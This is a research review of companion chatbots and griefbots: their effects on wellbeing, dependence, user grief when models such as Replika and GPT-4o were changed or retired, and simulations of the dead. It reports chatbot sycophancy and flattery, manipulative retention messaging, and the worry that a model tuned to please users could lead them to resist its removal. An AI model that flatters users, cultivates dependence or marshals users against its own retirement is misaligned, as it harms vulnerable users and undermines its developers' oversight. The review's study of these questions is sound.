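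For overall intensity of use, the pattern is reversed. Among people with an average number of close ties, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.25 higher. The increase was 0.36 for people whose circle was one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose circle was one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. The results could equally mean that heavy use helps isolated people most, and a single survey cannot show which interpretation is right.

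The wellbeing gap between isolated and better-connected people could widen even if companion chatbots harmed all their users equally, because isolated people are more likely to use them for company. Among Character.AI users, though, this would add very little to the gap, even if the whole link between companionship use and lower wellbeing (0.48) were due to harm from the chatbots. A person whose social circle was one standard deviation smaller would be 3 percentage points more likely to use them mainly for company, so the average extra loss would be 0.03 × 0.48, or about 0.014. By comparison, the smaller circle itself was associated with wellbeing 0.49 lower. The calculation leaves out people who do not use Character.AI, and isolated people may be more likely to start using a companion app.

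Other surveys suggest that isolated people may benefit most. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among those with less human connection. However, users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. These are correlations too, and the Guangzhou sample was not random. Lonely pensioners who choose to try a new app may already be more cheerful than those who don't, and may differ from them in other ways.

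Practical uses of chatbots may favour people who already have company. Rehearsing a hard conversation, for example, helps only those who have someone to talk to, such as a father or an old friend.

Displacement may also affect people who never use a chatbot. In their follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues point out that a telephone or a social network connects a user to another person, whereas a companion chatbot takes up the user's attention without connecting them to anyone. If a woman spends her evenings talking to a companion instead of ringing her brother, he loses her calls. Those calls may have been most of his company, even if she has a husband and a busy office. The researchers worry that many such losses could weaken communities, but they did not question users' friends and relatives in either study.

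## Do users become dependent, and what happens when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn?

A month of daily conversation with a friendly chatbot can make people sadder to stop, even though they enjoy it less than they did at first. Few users seem to lose control of their use, and researchers disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word for those who do. But some users become so attached that they grieve when a company withdraws their chatbot or changes it, even if the change is meant to make it safer.

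### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, as when they return to a café they enjoy, but not always. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive without making the drug more pleasant. An addicted person may therefore crave something they barely enjoy. A milder example is checking a phone for the tenth time in an evening without expecting anything good. A company cannot tell from counting return visits whether liking or wanting brought a user back.

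Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot. They defined this as a chatbot that jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and acts as if it is invested in the relationship.

The researchers needed a way to set the strength of this behaviour, and they used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a further list of numbers, the vector v, which they added to the activations at one layer:

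new activations = old activations + λv

A positive λ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, a negative λ makes them less likely, and at zero the model behaves as usual. The researchers applied the vector to Llama 3.1, whose inner workings are open to outsiders, and made five versions with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers steered the models with a vector instead of instructing them to be warm or cold, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, the models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered models. The vector also affected sycophancy, which rose from 37% on the researchers' test at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects of the friendlier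 versions may therefore come from their greater readiness to agree.

### Twenty conversations in a month

The main trial began with the 2,028 British adults whom Kirk and colleagues had surveyed about their use of AI, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one of the five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than those within either one.

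After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had gradually fallen while ratings of the others had risen at about the same rate. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. Developers who collect ratings after only one conversation will therefore tend to overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot later on.

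On the weekly question about sadness when the conversations ended, people with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose over the month in every group, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that the trial was ending and people were about to lose access. People also came to feel less understood by the chatbot over the month, especially by the friendlier versions. In a good human friendship, the sense of being understood tends to grow even though the excitement fades there too.

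Participants were most engaged and most attached when the strength of relationship-seeking (λ) was 0.5. At full strength, the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem to have put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found newer ones more relationship-seeking. They placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28, closer to 0.5 than to full strength.

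People's answers about sadness may be unreliable, so Kirk and colleagues also observed what participants did. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing. Still, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as in the single-session trial. Some of this was probably politeness, since people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

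Kirk and colleagues found no measurable improvement in people's lives that might make the attachment worthwhile. After a month, people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions had about the same emotional health (a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety) and social health (which covered loneliness and connection to others). The relationship-seeking versions lifted mood by 2.5 points more just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

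People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy were slightly better off and those who discussed personal matters were no worse off. The personal conversations may therefore have done no direct harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something more useful.

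### One extra case per 23 people

Because participants differed from the average, Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad participants were when the week's conversations ended.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
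| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person fitted this profile, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies shares of roughly 21% with the relationship-avoiding versions and 25% with the relationship-seeking ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version and people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking one. It was one additional person in 11, which implies shares of about 18% and 27%.

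This does not mean that one chatbot user in 23 becomes dependent. Most people with the profile would have had it with a cooler chatbot too, and no group in the trial went without AI for the whole month. The profile also depends on the direction of each change, not its size. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness on Fridays rose slightly would count, even if they forgot about the chatbot the following week. Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without feeling driven to go back. The participants were a cross-section of the British public, and nobody assessed them for a disorder.

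Some evidence suggested that the desire for AI companionship might last. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot for a month rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

### How common is dependence?

Estimates of dependence vary widely because researchers count different things. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked for use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. They surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week chatbot experiment a year earlier. Participants rated ten statements about problems such as losing sleep or hiding their use from others, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

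This may be an underestimate. Of the 149 people who finished the original experiment, 35 did not answer the later survey. Those 35 were more impulsive than the people who answered, and more likely to have had a mental health condition (74%, against 47%).

Suh and colleagues also found that people's reasons for using AI mattered more than how often they used it. Participants who wanted AI for company in 2024 tended to report more problems in 2025. In separate analyses, using AI to manage feelings and difficulties statistically accounted for 77% of this link, and frequency of use for 22%. But the problem scale includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so part of its link with emotional use comes from this overlap.

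In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished ordinary reliance on an AI for comfort from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They examined 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that were only role-play. Behaviour linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot on important decisions, appeared at least once in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The researchers saw evidence of harm in 10.5% of the histories.

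A single message was enough for a history to count towards the 63.2%, so the figure does not mean that most companion users are overreliant. A man who once asked Replika whether to leave his job would be in the same group as someone who let it make all their decisions. The figure for harm may be too low, because a user may lose a friend or stop sleeping without telling the chatbot.

OpenAI gave a far lower estimate in October 2025, saying that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. A low share is to be expected, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. That share would still be 750,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

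| Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British adults in the month-long trial | Sadness at parting rose while liking fell | 23% |
| American adults surveyed after a year | Average answer above the midpoint of the problem scale | 6.1% |
| Donated chats with companions | At least one behaviour linked to overreliance | 63.2% |
| The same chats | Evidence of harm | 10.5% |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |

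The survey comes closest to measuring dependence that disrupts people's lives, but with 114 participants it gives only a rough idea of how common such dependence is. No study here measured it in a large sample of people who use companion chatbots every day.

### Is it addiction?

Clinicians have no diagnosis of chatbot addiction, and the nearest is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises. People with it cannot control their gaming, put it before other interests and daily activities, and continue despite harm, typically for at least a year. Researchers also use a broader list of six signs of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation with the activity, changes in mood from doing it, a need for increasing amounts of it, distress when stopping, conflict with the rest of the person's life, and relapse after attempts to quit.

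*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. Some users said they could not stop playing out stories, others that they were attached to a companion, and others that they kept asking one question after another. The researchers think chatbots are hard to give up because, like a genie, they provide almost exactly what a user wants with very little effort. They also quote Character.AI's warning to people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

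Shen and colleagues found these accounts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". The posts are good evidence that some people feel they have lost control, but they cannot show how many. Shen and colleagues, like Suh and colleagues, cite critics who argue that researchers have not yet shown enough distress or disruption to justify the term "addiction".

Some of the usual signs of addiction also do not reliably distinguish it from affection. *Frictionless Love* (2026) describes changes in mood and deep attachment among companion users as consistent with behavioural addiction. But close friends also improve people's mood, and De Freitas treats distress at separation as a normal marker of attachment, along with wanting to stay close, turning to someone for comfort and drawing the confidence to do other things from the relationship. *Frictionless Love* also reports damage to human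 relationships, which is a better reason for concern.

One experiment suggests that a few weeks of emotional conversations with a chatbot do not make the average person dependent. In the study that preceded the survey by Suh and colleagues, 89 people talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about subjects such as stress and personal struggles. They grew more attached to it but reported no measurable increase in dependence. A year later, their problematic use did not differ significantly from that of participants who had used AI as usual.

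The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about whether a minority of users might be vulnerable to dependence, just as only a minority of people who try gambling become addicted.

Kirk and colleagues think their results differ from addiction in two ways. Larger doses of a drug usually strengthen dependence, but the most relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than the moderate one. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, whereas their participants mostly gained no measurable benefit. The researchers think chatbots are more likely to cause problems by taking time from sleep, exercise or other people.

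"Addiction" therefore seems right for someone who has repeatedly failed to cut down and whose work, sleep or relationships are suffering. "Attachment" is more accurate for a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening and would miss it badly, but otherwise lives as she wants to. Researchers who call both addicted will overstate how many people need treatment and may deter people who are ashamed to ask for it.

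### Replika's change of character

When a company changes or closes a chatbot, researchers can see how attached its users were without asking them to give it up. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines.

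De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Before Replika's update, users wrote 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it hardly moved around the same date in 2022 and fell slightly after a different update in June 2023. The update therefore almost certainly caused the rise, although upset users also had more reason to post.

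Anger at losing a paid feature would also produce negative posts. To separate anger from grief, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things permanently. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product in the survey, with average scores of 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. In another survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member.

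These users came from Replika's online communities, and nearly half of those in the mourning survey regarded the companion as a partner, so they were probably more attached than most. They were also predicting how they would grieve, which people often do badly. The surveys still help to explain the Reddit posts, because they suggest users felt they had lost a particular individual. The researchers attribute this to a perceived change of identity, since a companion that suddenly turns cold may seem to be a different one with the same name.

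On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old Replikas.

### The closure of Soulmate

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user called Mike lost Anne, a companion he had created there. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, according to Scientific American.

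*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's study of how users understood the closure. Some described it as a deletion, some as a departure and others as a death. Those who saw the companion as a personality that could exist anywhere tried to recreate it on another service, whereas those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. According to Nguyen and colleagues, some users also reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

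### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some users treated it as a companion. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Some users were already grieving the loss of GPT-4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

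Lai read 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from that first week or so. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

Many people were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. In Lai's data, 31% of posts that explicitly complained of losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Both groups expressed grief about equally often. This suggests that advance notice and a period in which users could choose might reduce the anger without easing the grief much. But only 72 posts made the complaint explicitly, and the whole collection came from 381 accounts.

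OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement, despite the notice. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing could replace it. Of all posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about finding an alternative.

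*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest over GPT-4o's removal was grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That fits many of the posts, but not those of people who had built their work around GPT-4o. One user described the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a "huge blow".

The protesters were also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, averaging nearly ten posts each. According to De Freitas, Replika's change provoked more sadness and more signs of poor mental health on Reddit than the switch to GPT-5 did. After both changes, people who had described being attached to the chatbot were more likely to express poor mental health. ChatGPT users in general felt less close to it than to other people, even acquaintances and strangers.

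### When the correction hurts

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering. Wu reports that when the company later described GPT-5 as safer, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. If OpenAI was right, the people who relied most on GPT-4o had the most to gain from the change but were also the most likely to grieve over it. Replika's case differs because regulators were trying to protect children, while many of those who suffered were adults who regarded themselves as being in a relationship with the chatbot.

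Keeping the old chatbot spares users the grief of losing it but lets the harm continue, and new users may become attached to it. Replika's compromise of restoring the old version only for earlier users prevents new users from becoming attached to that version. It would be a poor remedy for a chatbot that encourages dependence, because it would not help the most dependent users.

In September 2025, OpenAI made a narrower change. ChatGPT could now switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This replaced GPT-4o in the conversations where its flattery could do the most damage, but users attached to it might also find their companion unfamiliar just when they had asked it for comfort.

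*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also mentions the worry that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to fight its removal. This could happen without the model having any wish to survive, if training it to please people made them attached enough to protest. A company could then find that the chatbot least healthy for users is the hardest to withdraw. The protest in August 2025 did bring GPT-4o back, but OpenAI retired it six months later despite a larger protest.

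These conflicts will probably recur. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that relationships with companions have no natural end and that users remain exposed to a company's decision to discontinue the product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts more such endings as new laws require companies to protect vulnerable users, and says that no platform has yet carefully designed an ending.

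Whether the benefit outweighs the grief depends on how long each lasts, which nobody has measured. The Replika posts stayed unusually negative for almost a month, until the data ended. Zhao's volunteers became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, but they had agreed to stop and had mostly used it for work. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before a withdrawal until many months after it to learn whether attached users are eventually better off.

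## What happens when bereaved people talk to simulations of the dead?

Most mourners researchers have interviewed found it comforting to talk to a simulation of someone who had died. Some felt that they had said a goodbye they had missed, or that the dead person had forgiven them. But nobody knows whether such conversations ease grief in the long run or prolong it. As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a randomised trial measuring grief symptoms in people who use these simulations.

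### How people build a griefbot

Griefbots are built from what the dead person left behind, such as messages, emails, photographs and voice recordings, but this material is rarely enough. A guest on Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, who had tried several ways of making a griefbot, explains that the mourner also has to describe the person, perhaps as a father with a sense of humour who liked talking about fishing. The griefbot is therefore based partly on how the mourner sees the person.

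The simplest way to simulate a dead person is with a prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation. It might tell a chatbot to speak as Margaret, a retired nurse who called her grandson "pet" and distrusted restaurants. This doesn't require changing the model, so anyone can do it with an ordinary assistant.

Thirty years of emails may not fit in a prompt, so some systems keep them in a searchable store. When the grandson mentions Cornwall, the system finds two emails about a holiday there and adds them to the prompt before the model replies.

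Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the dead person's own messages, which makes their vocabulary and turns of phrase more likely in its replies. One mourner interviewed for *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) was a software engineer who had trained a chatbot on his conversations with his late father. Developers can combine these methods and add a voice cloned from recordings. The psychological effects of hearing a dead person's reproduced voice are still unclear, according to *The Sound of Grief*.

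With all three methods, the model makes up what is missing from the record. If the emails never mention what Margaret thought of her grandson's girlfriend, the model will usually produce an opinion that suits a retired nurse who distrusted restaurants. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) contrasts these generative systems with retrieval systems, which only present existing material. A retrieval system could play a recording of Margaret describing her own wedding, but it could not comment on her grandson's. Manevich and Haber think a generative griefbot may give a stronger sense of the person's presence but is more likely to misrepresent them.

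### Who builds them

Some simulations are made while the person is still alive. HereAfter AI invites customers to submit recordings and photographs for relatives to interact with after the customer dies, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*. The journalist David Kushner made a "MomBot" of his 92-year-old mother. A living person can decide what to include and correct mistakes.

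Other services build the simulation after a death, from material the mourner supplies. Some are meant to be used for longer than others. Séance AI, for example, is meant for short-term use, to give a sense of closure, according to Undark (2024). Lu and colleagues cite a report of more than 600 orders in China for custom-made digital people within a year, at prices from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan.

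Many mourners build their own simulations of the dead. Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people who had talked to a simulation for at least a month. Twenty had used a general-purpose assistant, usually ByteDance's Doubao. Griefbot firms' customer figures leave out these users, so they may understate how common griefbots are.

### Ten early users

Xygkou and colleagues interviewed nine men and one woman, recruited mainly through Facebook and Reddit. Five used a chatbot to simulate the dead person. The other five used Replika as a friend or partner, although one also wanted to pretend briefly that it was a close friend who had died before he could say goodbye.

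Several participants wanted a conversation that death had prevented. One man, who had never been close to his father, asked a simulation what his father might have said if they had talked openly. He called this "strangely therapeutic", and was touched when the chatbot offered to pray for him, as his father would have done. Another, whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, said he used a chatbot that resembled her to refresh his memories. The software engineer let his daughter, who had never met her grandfather, talk to the simulation on special days. She then brought her questions to him, and he answered those the chatbot could not.

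Participants knew they were talking to a program. They forgave many of its mistakes, and some attributed them to the dead person's own failings. One of Li and Lan's interviewees did the same when a simulation of his elderly uncle forgot things. But knowing that a griefbot is a program may not prevent false hope. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes Rebecca Nolan, who learned that her mother was dying while she was building a "Dadbot". Part of her thought that if it worked, she would not have to lose her mother as well.

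Xygkou and colleagues conclude that a simulation can offer a "soft landing" after a death. Six of the ten participants had used their chatbot for less than a year, which would fit with people using it temporarily and stopping once they feel better. But people also stop for other reasons. One man gave up on his friendship with his Replika in frustration after it began to act as though it were angry with him.

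The researchers recruited people who were already using chatbots, and they acknowledge that this may explain why every participant had formed a connection with one. The chatbots were also primitive by current standards. Project December, which three participants used, ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer griefbots are likely to give fewer of the nonsensical replies that reminded participants they were talking to a machine.

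### A crutch and a scarf

Half of Li and Lan's interviewees had used a simulation for more than six months, and two had used one for two years. The interviewees put considerable effort into the simulations. One woman wrote out a timeline of how she and her late boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another corrected her simulated father when he sounded wrong, telling him, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

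One interviewee felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She called the simulation and said afterwards, "It felt like she was forgiving me." She knew it was not real. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will probably give a forgiving reply to almost anything, so the reply is poor evidence of what the grandmother would have said. Putting her guilt into words and imagining a kind answer may still have helped the woman.

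A 29-year-old woman compared a chatbot simulating her grandmother to a crutch that could support her for a moment. She had told it about her grandmother's warmth, regrets and illnesses but had left out anything that might shame the family. When she showed it an old photograph, it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up, but the only person who might have told her was her dead grandmother.

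Even when a griefbot invents nothing, it can change how someone remembers the dead. A mourner chooses which stories to tell it, and hearing them repeated makes them more vivid, while the untold stories fade. One woman Li and Lan interviewed said her vague memories of her grandmother had deepened through these conversations. Another said she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn her father had been, because she did not want him to be like that. People idealise the dead even without technology, and Li and Lan did not compare their interviewees with mourners who had only photographs. They also relied on people's own accounts and did not check them with relatives or against records.

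Many interviewees worried about relying on the simulation too much. One young man was afraid to treat it as his friend in case he got hurt again. The simulation's mistakes helped people stay detached, since an answer that contradicted a real memory could break the illusion at once. More accurate griefbots may therefore make it harder to stay detached.

### Two conversations with a "generative ghost"

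In the studies by Xygkou and by Li and Lan, participants had chosen to use a chatbot before the researchers met them. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder instead gave people a simulation and observed how they used it (*Designing Conversations with the Dead*, 2026). They recruited 16 adults aged 22 to 50 who had lost a close relative or friend and were willing to try one.

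Each participant described the dead person's personality and way of speaking. A researcher pasted the description into GPT-4, passed messages between the model and the participant, and lightly edited the replies. Everyone had two text conversations of about 20 minutes, in random order. The chatbot spoke as the dead person in one ("I love tulips") and about them in the other, like a family archivist ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip").

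Most participants preferred the first-person version. One woman said of it, "I can see her. I can feel her," and felt she was getting the closure she needed. Another remembered her grandmother's promise to visit her after death, and thanked the chatbot for keeping it. But one participant found the first-person version "almost too real" and preferred the third-person one. Another thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who had always talked at her rather than with her.

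The third-person version was meant to keep some distance between the user and the dead, but it often failed to. Several participants began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man asked it, as if it were his grandfather, whether he was on the right path in life. So a company cannot assume that users will treat its griefbot as a narrator just because it speaks in the third person.

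Participants cared more about how the chatbot spoke than about whether it had its facts right. One man's simulated stepfather had the correct background but greeted him as "champ", a word his real stepfather would never have used. After that, the man could not get back into the conversation. Others objected to long, dry replies that read like emails.

According to CU Boulder, all 16 said they would use the technology again, although some feared becoming too reliant on it. Almost all worried about what it might do to grieving people close to them. One woman said her brother was still asking months later, "How could she do this to me?" She feared that he would become addicted to looking for an answer, and that no answer would ever be enough.

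These worries could be well founded, since the woman knew her brother and had just felt how powerful the conversation was. But people tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are. Lu and colleagues heard similar fears of dependence from 25 people in Guangdong, who did not need to have used a griefbot to take part. Manning and colleagues suggest that their participants' concern for others partly reflects general anxiety about AI.

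The Colorado sessions were more controlled than ordinary use. A facilitator stayed on camera, another researcher checked every reply, and each reply took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive. People who liked two supervised conversations might react differently to using a griefbot alone at night for a year, with instant replies.

### Whom the participants had lost

The participants in these three studies had mostly lost grandparents, parents or friends.

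| Study | Grandparent | Parent or step-parent | Partner | Child | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xygkou and colleagues | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Li and Lan | 13 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Manning and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Only three of the 52 participants had lost a partner, and none had lost a child. Manevich and Haber cite a meta-analysis in which losing a child or partner was among the factors that predicted prolonged grief disorder. The interviews therefore provide very little evidence about some of the mourners at greatest risk. A young adult who enjoys hearing a grandmother's endearments again is in a very different position from a mother who could talk to a simulation of her dead son every night.

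### Ordinary chatbots as support

Bereaved people also use chatbots that do not imitate anyone. One of Xygkou's participants, a widower with few social skills, made Replika his romantic partner. He said it had saved his life when he was close to suicide, and that its encouragement gave him the confidence to visit his parents for coffee and go to restaurants again. Another man talked to his Replika about his stepfather's death and sometimes followed its meditation exercises. He had also been skipping his friends' weekly board game nights, although he did not blame the chatbot.

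The widower reported seeing more people while he was using the chatbot, which is the opposite of social displacement. But the restaurants he returned to had only recently reopened, and many widowed people start going out again over time, so Replika may not be the only reason.

Most participants did not want a chatbot instead of people. The only woman among them valued having somewhere to repeat herself without annoying anyone, but found talking to her friends and family more effective. Most also preferred a human therapist for professional help with grief. One exception was a man who had grieved for his brother for decades and felt therapists had judged him harshly. He believed his chatbot had completely removed the distress his painful memories used to cause.

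Grief Coach is a service that sends mourners support by text message. *Family Bereavement Support Interventions in Specialist Adult Palliative Care*, a review of bereavement services, describes it as a chatbot-based programme that subscribers appreciated. People who had subscribed for six months or more found it somewhat more helpful than newer subscribers did, perhaps because its benefits build up or because people who found it unhelpful had already cancelled.

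### Griefbots in therapy

Hatherley and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, argue that griefbots could extend methods that grief therapists already use. In one of these, the empty chair exercise, a therapist asks the patient to speak to the dead person as if they were sitting in the chair, and then to answer as the dead person. Some studies have found that this reduces the symptoms of severe, lasting grief. But patients who avoid reminders of the death can find it difficult, according to Nautilus' *Should We Bring the Dead Back to Life*, which also describes proposals to treat prolonged grief disorder with virtual reality.

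In Hatherley's proposal, a griefbot would answer as the dead person. The patient might first write the dead person a letter, then try the empty-chair exercise, and only then talk to the simulation, with each step more vivid than the last. The therapist would then help the patient use it less and less. Building the griefbot could also be a form of art therapy, since the patient would have to decide which sayings, habits and faults to keep, much as people do when filling a memory box. Most current services leave little room for such decisions because they offer a menu of preset traits.

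The evidence for the empty-chair exercise may not apply to griefbots. In the usual exercise, the patient supplies both sides of the conversation and may discover what they believe or hope the dead person would say. A griefbot generates the dead person's side, which can include things the patient never imagined. Hatherley and colleagues mention Christi Angel, a practising Christian who was using a simulation of her late partner without a therapist when it told her that he was "in hell".

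Therapists could reduce this risk by choosing patients carefully. They already avoid such exercises with some people who have severe traumatic stress or symptoms of delusion. Another option is a deepfake, in which software makes the therapist look like the dead person on a screen. The therapist decides what to say, so the software cannot generate a cruel remark by accident. Hatherley and colleagues object that the patient has no part in creating the deepfake, and that a therapist cannot reproduce a stranger's way of speaking as well as a model trained on that person's messages.

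Supervision has limits too. In one of the paper's examples, a therapist asks a young man to talk to a simulation of his mother during the week, keep a journal and bring it to the next session. The therapist would know only what he chose to write down, unless he also shared the conversations. Hatherley and colleagues do not recommend using griefbots in therapy yet and call for research into whether they help. The Colorado team has begun a study with mental health professionals.

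### What researchers have not measured

*Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, May 2026), a systematic review of 30 articles found through seven databases, reports that digital technologies can reduce grief and depression. It also lists risks such as overreliance and misrepresentation of the dead. However, the review also covers online support groups, memorial websites, virtual reality and therapy delivered over the internet. A reduction in grief after online therapy with a trained clinician does not show that a griefbot would have the same effect.

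A proper test of griefbots is feasible, because researchers have already run one for another grief technology. *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App* describes a randomised trial of Alba, an app that gives grieving adolescents information, advice and exercises. The researchers compared the app with a website that offered a little of the same information, measuring symptoms of prolonged grief at the start and after two, six and twelve months. A similar trial of griefbots could show whether early comfort lasts and whether some people get worse.

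Grief usually softens over time, so a fall in symptoms among griefbot users would, by itself, be weak evidence that the griefbots helped. Mourners can also write to the dead or imagine their replies without a simulation. *Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs (LMH-4-DCP)* reports that in a pilot study of Living Memory Home, a website for such exercises, 100 people had fewer symptoms of prolonged grief after a week. Researchers could compare a griefbot with writing letters to the dead to learn whether the simulated replies add anything.

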